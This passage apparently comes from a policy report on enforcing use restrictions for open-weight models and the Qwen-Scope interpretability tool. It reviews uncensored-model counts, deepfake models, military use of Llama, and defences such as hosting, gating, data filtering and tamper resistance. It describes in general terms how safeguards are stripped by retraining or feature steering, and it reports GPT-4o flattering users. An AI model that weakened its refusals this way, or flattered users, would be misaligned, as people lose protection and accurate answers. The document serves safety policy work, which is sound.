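The same thing could easily happen to Qwen-Scope's ban. A programmer might put a few Qwen-Scope features into a free tool for adjusting a chatbot's style and release the tool under the MIT licence. Users would then steer a Qwen model with Alibaba's features without having seen the card.

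### Models with their safeguards removed

The number of people who remove models' safeguards and share the result is a more direct sign of how people treat safeguards. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or cards and found 8,608 repositories of language models. To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

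The total is less certain than the test because the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which probably picked up some models whose makers had left the safeguards in place. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a newer count that used a language model to sort the search results and discarded about 30% of them. That left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The two counts used different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

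Many of these models don't violate any licence. Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid retraining a Qwen model so that it stops refusing requests, and most Qwen models have that licence or a similar one. Llama models, however, come with Meta's use policy, whose current version forbids circumventing safeguards.

Modified Llama models and modified Qwen models each make up roughly 30% of the repositories, based on the shares that 10a Labs reports. This gives no sign that Meta's terms discouraged many hobbyists. If they had, one might expect far fewer modified Llama models than modified Qwen models. The comparison is rough, because the families differ in popularity and age, and some of the Llama models came with earlier versions of the policy.

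Removing these models is also difficult because each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, often under other people's accounts or on other websites. One account that supplied 936 of the copies (11%) disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and it isn't clear whether the company or the account's owner removed it. Either way, copies of the same models can remain elsewhere.

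10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that people had built with these models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. Security testers and novelists who want help writing a convincing murderer, for example, have reason to prefer a model that doesn't refuse.

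### Sexual deepfakes and the websites that host them

Image generators provide the clearest evidence of harm to particular people. Stable Diffusion's licence has restricted its use since 2022, but people have adapted the model to imitate real individuals without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for such versions on Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image generators.

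On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Not all of the targets were famous. One was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers then examined versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image generator, in more detail. They identified about 2,080 as deepfake models, 96% of which imitated women.

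The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many of the models were used to make sexual content. But 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and one model's description mentioned training on sexually explicit material, which suggests that some were used this way.

The study mainly tests the websites' rules, since it doesn't check each model against the licence of the generator it came from. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content about people without their explicit consent, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people but not the models that could make them, so someone could upload such a model with an innocent sample picture without breaking the rule as written.

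Stricter enforcement worked better. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for generating child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month.

Civitai later banned all deepfake content of real people. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), investigators suggest that people then moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, which relies largely on users' reports to find them. If Civitai had about 34,000 such models when the ban began, roughly one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may be on smaller websites or private computers. The ban probably made many of the models harder for casual users to find, but it didn't get rid of them.

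Civitai could remove the models because they were on its own servers, but Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had no comparable way to do so. A developer's best chance of enforcing a restriction may therefore be to persuade the website hosting a model to apply its own rules.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported a case in which the first three steps of enforcement were easy. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process military intelligence, and called it ChatBIT.

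Meta's terms forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The researchers had published their names, employers, the model and its purpose, so Meta didn't have to search for a violation. A company spokeswoman told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

Pomfret and Pang pointed out that the models were public and that Meta had limited ways of enforcing its terms. The researchers already had the files, and a lawsuit against a foreign army's academy would have been unlikely to succeed. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, still described enforcing Meta's military ban as a challenge.

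The damage may have been small, since the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, and a Meta vice president questioned how much they could achieve with so few. Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper didn't specify whether anyone had put it into service. But Reuters also mentioned a second paper, in which researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company described using Llama 2 for training in electronic warfare.

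That same month, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald called the decision an exception to Meta's acceptable use policy, which Meta's announcement doesn't mention.

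Meta extended the arrangement to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

The exceptions don't make the ban invalid, because a rights holder can let some people do what it forbids to others, but they do change what the ban means. Meta's policy banned all military use of Llama, but the company now decides whether such use is acceptable based on whose military it is. Alibaba's right of final interpretation would similarly let it approve of one user's edit and object to another's.

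### The users with something to lose

The same case is also evidence that restrictions can work. The Chinese researchers went ahead without permission, but Meta publicly gave permission to American contractors. A company like Lockheed Martin has lawyers who read licences, government customers who ask questions, and a lot of money to lose. Meta had political reasons for the announcement, but permission would also have been useful to contractors that took the ban seriously.

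Even a small chance of punishment can matter to a company. A 1% chance of losing $10 million is an expected cost of $100,000, which may be more than the company would gain by using one particular model. An anonymous hobbyist faces a smaller chance of a much smaller loss.

Companies do react to licence terms in ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues report that when the owner of Terraform, a program for managing computing infrastructure, changed its licence, more than 140 companies moved to OpenTofu, an independent version, within six weeks. They also cite a court in Milan that treated a company's commercial distribution as copyright infringement because the company had not complied with an open-source licence. Neither case concerned a ban on harmful uses, but both give companies a reason to check what they have agreed to.

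Businesses that host AI models show some sign of similar caution. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one model without safeguards among the 529 on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Hugging Face had thousands of models without safeguards at the time. Businesses seem much less willing to offer such models to customers than individuals are to upload them. Low demand could explain part of the difference, as could worries about reputation or the law that have nothing to do with licences.

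A clear written restriction from the original developer also makes it easier for a hosting website to judge a complaint, and the site can remove a file for breaking its rules without proving a case in court. Copyright owners have already put this kind of pressure on hosts. In 2023, a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books that people had been sharing under an MIT license label. By then, several companies had trained models on it.

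So Alibaba's ban could matter to a company that wants to sell a product built with Qwen-Scope, or to a website that receives a complaint about one, but it is much less likely to matter to the office worker.

### Could better tools find violations?

In a 2025 study of behavioural-use licences, McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Existing programs that scan software for licensed code could be extended to show that a company uses a particular model, but they are less useful for finding out what the company does with it. For example, a scanner might find StarCoder in a hospital's software without revealing whether the hospital uses it to make medical decisions or to tidy up a website.

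McDuff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints, distinctive traits that let a developer recognise its own model inside someone else's product, and watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output. They also propose a public place to report violations, based on the forums where programmers discuss breaches of open-source licences. They worry that smaller developers, who often lack the staff to track their models, will otherwise not know whether anyone obeys their terms.

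Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that checks the licences of an application and its models for conflicts and recommends a compatible licence. It found a solution for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Many developers may therefore be choosing the wrong licence out of convenience or ignorance, and a timely warning could correct them, but it would not stop someone who understands the terms and ignores them.

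These proposals would help less with an interpretability tool than with a model. A watermark could at best show that a Qwen model wrote an insult. It wouldn't show whether the user had strengthened a feature or just asked for an insult, or whether the feature came from Qwen-Scope or Kroonen AI. If someone used Qwen-Scope only during training, a fingerprint of the finished model might identify the underlying Qwen model, but not the tool. Public reports could help when the violation is public, as it was with ChatBIT.

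### The cost to careful researchers

People who publish their work are the easiest to catch. A safety researcher who uses Qwen-Scope to test whether harmless edits weaken refusals will normally report the model, the SAE, the features and the number of harmful replies, and put their name on the paper. Alibaba gets no information from the office worker, but the paper gives it everything it needs for the first three steps.

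The ban's vague exception for scientific research may not cover such a test. Alibaba might never object, but a cautious university lawyer has to consider what the text permits, and a doctoral student may not want a thesis that depends on the company's goodwill.

Klyman warns that strict enforcement of use policies can keep researchers out and limit beneficial uses. On a hosted service, a researcher who tests a model with harmful requests can look just like an attacker and lose their account. Alibaba can't cut off access to Qwen-Scope on someone's own computer, so its restrictions would hinder research mostly by deterring researchers from trying. This effect is hard to measure because there is usually no record of experiments that researchers decided not to run.

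Some researchers would choose a different tool. For example, a team studying how steering affects refusals could use Gemma Scope 2, subject to Google's policy for the models. The team would lose little, but Alibaba would learn less about the weaknesses of its own models.

Careful researchers also tend to set their own limits. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any deepfakes and submitted their study to a university ethics committee. A vague prohibition does little to restrain such researchers further, but it can give them a reason to abandon a useful test.

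## What can a developer do besides writing terms?

A developer that can't enforce its terms after a download can still decide what people download and who gets it. It can keep a tool on its own servers, give it only to approved people, or leave parts of it out of the release. It can also change the model so that someone who weakens its safeguards gains less.

| Measure | What it can prevent | Cost to researchers | Does it survive a download? |
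|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting the tool | Misuse through the developer's own service | They depend on the service and can't inspect the files | No |
| Gated download | Anonymous downloads from the developer | Delay, and sometimes refusal | No, because users can pass on the files |
| Partial release | Easy use of the missing parts | Gaps in their audits | Yes, until someone rebuilds the parts |
| Filtering training data | The model learning a dangerous subject | A model that is weaker in that subject | Yes, but people can supply the knowledge later |
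| Training against modification | Cheap retraining | Some loss of related abilities | Yes, until someone retrains for long enough |
| Testing before release | A release the developer would regret | Delay | Not applicable |

### Keeping the tool on a server

Goodfire hosted an interpretability tool before offering one for download. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted service of its kind. Customers could read and steer features in Llama models, but the models and the SAEs stayed on Goodfire's computers.

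McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply by email to study the removed features, and Goodfire assessed each request.

The output filter could make up for mistakes in the choice of features. If someone used a harmless-looking feature that Goodfire had left in, such as "brand identity", to weaken the model's refusals, the filter could still catch the harmful text in its replies.

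Eighteen days after the launch, Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember for download, one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It had removed toxic features from these files too, so downloaded copies lack them, but the monitoring ran on Goodfire's servers and doesn't cover those copies. A developer can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off.

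Hosting also lets a company undo a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. It couldn't do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

But researchers lose a hosted tool when the company stops supporting it. Goodfire deprecated its SAE demonstration and the service behind it in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. Anyone who published a result obtained through Ember would need another way to repeat it, while the downloaded SAEs still work.

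### Choosing who gets the files

With a gated download, people have to log in and accept terms before they can get the files. The developer can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Even automatic approval would fix one legal weakness of Qwen-Scope's ban, since everyone who downloaded the tool from Alibaba would have clicked to agree to the ban.

Requiring approval to download a tool doesn't stop an approved user from posting a copy elsewhere. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 users and over 99% with 5,000. So a developer might contain a tool for a while by vetting a small group, but not by giving access to anyone who fills out a form.

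A drawback of vetting is that the developer chooses who may examine its models. It might reject a harsh critic or overlook a student at a university it has never heard of.

The developer could treat vetting as a temporary stage. Casper and colleagues favour starting with partial access, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before a full release. Alibaba could have given Qwen-Scope to 20 outside teams for three months and asked some of them to try to weaken the models' refusals. If those teams did no better than people already do by retraining the models, Alibaba could then have released the tool to everyone, with better evidence than it has now.

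### Leaving parts out

A developer could also publish an SAE without its labels, without certain features, or for only some of a model's layers. How much this protects anyone depends on how hard the missing parts are to rebuild.

A developer can withhold the labels for a tool's features, but labels are the easiest part for others to recreate. The Qwen team found its toxicity features by comparing toxic and clean texts, and a few hundred examples per language worked almost as well as thousands.

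A developer can delete a feature by removing its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder, but a close copy may remain. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied hundreds of SAEs and found separate features with nearly identical directions. The problem was worse among the features that contribute most to the activations. A developer who deletes one feature for violent threats might therefore leave another that does much the same thing.

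If a developer leaves a layer out of an SAE release, other people can train an SAE for that layer themselves. Kroonen AI trained one for a single layer of a Qwen model in four hours, and Zhang and Wang trained SAEs for small and medium-sized models on four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Training SAEs is harder for large models, so leaving out layers would protect those models more.

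A stricter option is to publish only the SAE's encoder, so that people can read features but don't have the directions for editing them. This wouldn't work for long either, because a user with the model and the encoder can collect many pairs of activations and feature strengths and estimate the decoder by linear regression, which is much easier than training a whole SAE.

Removing features also makes a model harder to check. If Alibaba released Qwen-Scope without any of the features it associated with deception, an outside group using it to look for deception might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model was honest. Removing the toxicity features would likewise hinder a company that needs them to build a toxicity filter.

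Auditors need the ordinary features as well. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. The team has missed features that do contribute to deception but have harmless descriptions. Barez and colleagues advise analysts to state how much of the model they examined. Outsiders can do this only if the developer tells them what it left out.

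Partial release is therefore most useful against casual misuse. Someone moving sliders on a web page can't strengthen a feature that was withheld, and most such users won't train a replacement. If a developer withholds features, it should at least follow Goodfire in offering them to safety researchers.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Restricting the tool leaves the model's knowledge in place. If a model has never learned a dangerous subject, someone who steers it into answering gets a poor answer. An SAE trained on that model would also have less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

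In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can do this by filtering the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full collection, and others from versions without documents related to biological threats. They measured the effect with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

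The filter had two stages. The first kept every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 92% of documents. A small classifier could then read the rest and keep harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

In the main part of training, which used 500 billion tokens, both filtered versions left out every document the list had caught (8.42% of the total), without using the classifier. In the final 50 billion tokens, the strict version again left out every document the list had caught (9.36%), while the milder version used the classifier and left out 4.96%.

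On questions without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models improved after retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, but stayed well below the unfiltered model. By comparison, people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own activations when a forbidden subject comes up.

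In another test, which resembles steering, the researchers searched for changes to the activations at five layers that would make the models answer correctly. The filtered models resisted these changes well on questions without answer options but surprisingly poorly on multiple-choice questions. The team suspects that the changes helped the models guess from the options without giving them any knowledge. The test didn't involve an SAE, but it is some evidence that filtering would also withstand feature editing.

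The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the information.

In 2025 the study's lead author thought this weakness was less serious, because a person with a search tool could read the same information without the model. In a forum post, O'Brien (2026) now considers that view a mistake, made when most people used AI as a chatbot. O'Brien can program but still gains a great deal from AI agents that run experiments day and night, and an attacker could gain in the same way. O'Brien also worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution.

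Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but removing toxic text or very narrow topics does not. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent the violent or discriminatory content that Alibaba bans. Casper and colleagues also note that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so its effectiveness seems to depend on how it is done.

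### Filtering in newer models

Later in 2026, researchers extended filtering to models that work with proteins instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at other tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The lost ability may be one that vaccine researchers need.

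The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tried filtering on a much larger model. Baptista reported for Reuters in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks.

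In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak". Moonshot also ran the test before anyone outside the company could retrain the model, so the results don't show how long the reduction will last.

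Hacking is a hard case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a model has to recognise a security flaw to help a company repair it.

### Making retraining harder

Besides filtering the training data, a developer can train a model to be bad at a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to a fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

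To test the result, researchers retrained the models on medical papers and measured how much text each one needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed, model with 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
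| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering plus steps in the opposite direction | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, the new method required about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone. It hardly affected the model's general ability to predict text, but the model became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

An attacker could still undo the effect with only two million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion the larger model was trained on. The benefit grew with model size, but the largest model in the study is far smaller than Qwen3.5-27B, and it is unclear whether the trend would hold at that size.

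These figures look much worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, and a model can get better at that partly by picking up the style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions.

Methods applied after the main training have done less well. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) identifies only two published methods, RepNoise and TAR, that give publicly available language models some resistance to harmful retraining. It adds that this retraining can defeat the newer methods too. The *Deep Ignorance* team decided not to use TAR because in earlier tests it had resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent.

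Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can realistically aim to make retraining so slow and expensive that fewer people bother.

### Testing the model and the tool together

Before releasing a tool, a developer can test what it adds for someone who has already weakened the model's safeguards. Testing the tool only on the intact model can give the wrong answer, as the made-up results below illustrate. The score is compliance multiplied by accuracy, as in FAR.AI's safety-gap study.

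| Version of the model | Complies | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 5% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Steered with the tool | 60% | 75% | 0.45 |
| Retrained | 90% | 70% | 0.63 |
| Retrained and steered | 95% | 72% | 0.68 |

The tool raises the released model's score from 0.04 to 0.45, which is a large increase, but it adds only 0.05 to the 0.63 that people can already reach by retraining. If the developer had made the model resistant to retraining, so that retraining reached only 0.10, the same tool would be a much more serious concern.

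This testing has to be thorough. *TamperBench* (2026) presents a public toolkit for it and uses the toolkit to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers searched through many settings, since a poor choice could make a fragile model look robust. Tests of steering need the same care, because the useful range of strengths can be narrow, as it was in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment. A developer that tested each feature at only one strength could easily miss a harmful effect. Barez and colleagues suggest testing against attackers assumed to have full knowledge of the safeguards.

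Testing can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to act on the results. The British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 before its weights were released. TechInformed reported that it scored 32% on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. In 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice, which the best comparison models did in 20 tasks on average. But its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and Moonshot then released the weights.

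Before running the test, a developer could decide which result would delay a release and publish that threshold. A bad result would then be harder to explain away.

### What conferences ask researchers

University researchers also release SAEs, usually without a legal department or a safety team. For many of them, a conference checklist is the only formal reminder to consider misuse. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, asks whether a paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", which means the paper poses no such risk.

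Zhang and Wang answered "N/A" for the SAEs they released with their study, explaining that these were interpretability tools for small and medium-sized models "with no demonstrated dual-use risk". This answer is defensible, since there is little evidence that SAEs help attackers. But a risk can also be undemonstrated because nobody has looked for it, and the checklist has no question about whether authors have looked.

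The question was also written with other releases in mind. Its examples are language models, image generators and collections of data from the internet, so researchers writing an SAE paper can reasonably conclude that the question doesn't apply to them.

Answering yes wouldn't require much either. The guidelines list requiring users to follow usage guidelines as a possible safeguard, along with restricted access and safety filters. Alibaba could therefore cite its ban on misuse, even though the ban does nothing to stop someone who has the files. It would be more useful to ask whether the authors had tried using the tool to weaken a model's refusals, and what happened. Such a test might take an afternoon for a small SAE.

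### Better documents

Terms would still be useful alongside these measures. To improve them, Chae and colleagues propose giving each open-weight model a safety card, a standard acceptable use policy and a licence that includes the policy.

The safety card would give specific findings instead of general warnings. A developer would report, for example, that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests made directly, and then give results for role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks. The developer would also state how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, what they had not tested, and which other models shaped this one, including any that wrote its training examples or judged its answers. Anyone who modified the model would have to update the card.

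Chae and colleagues adopt the policy Meta wrote for Llama 4 instead of writing their own, and they rewrite the Apache 2.0 licence to cover models and their output. They attach the policy to the licence as an exhibit and add a section that lets the developer terminate the permission of anyone found to be in material breach of it.

The table shows what would change if Alibaba used these documents for its models and for Qwen-Scope.

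| Problem with the present terms | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|
| The ban is in a model card and may not be part of the licence | Solved, because the policy is part of the licence |
| The models' permissive licences allow what Alibaba's Usage Policy forbids | Solved for new releases, but not for models already under Apache 2.0 |
| "Interfere with model capabilities" has no clear meaning | Solved, because Meta's policy replaces the phrase |
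| The ban can disappear when people share the files | Partly solved, because they must pass on the licence, though some won't |
| Users don't click to accept anything | Solved only if the download page adds that step |
| Copyright may not protect the weights | Not solved |
| Alibaba can't see what people do on their own computers | Not solved |

The new licence refers to "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone. This would help the developer if a court recognised some other right in the weights, but a licence can't create a right the developer doesn't have.

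The draft doesn't specify who decides whether a user is in material breach, so a developer might claim that power, much as Alibaba does with its right of final interpretation. A licence that lists forbidden uses also can't count as open source under the usual definition. And since Meta's policy forbids circumventing safeguards, a researcher who steers a model to test whether its refusals hold would need an explicit exception.

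The safety card would need adapting for interpretability tools, because the template covers retraining and editing a model's weights but not steering. A card for Qwen-Scope could also report what share of the tested features weakened refusals, and by how much. Alibaba could publish the totals but name the features only to researchers it had vetted, to avoid giving attackers a list.

Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits won't be enough to enforce the terms. They suggest having users acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, making it easier to report misuse, giving well-documented models more prominence on hosting websites, and removing models that people repeatedly misuse. They leave it to future research to test whether any of this reduces misuse. Researchers could compare misuse of models that have complete documents with misuse of models that don't.
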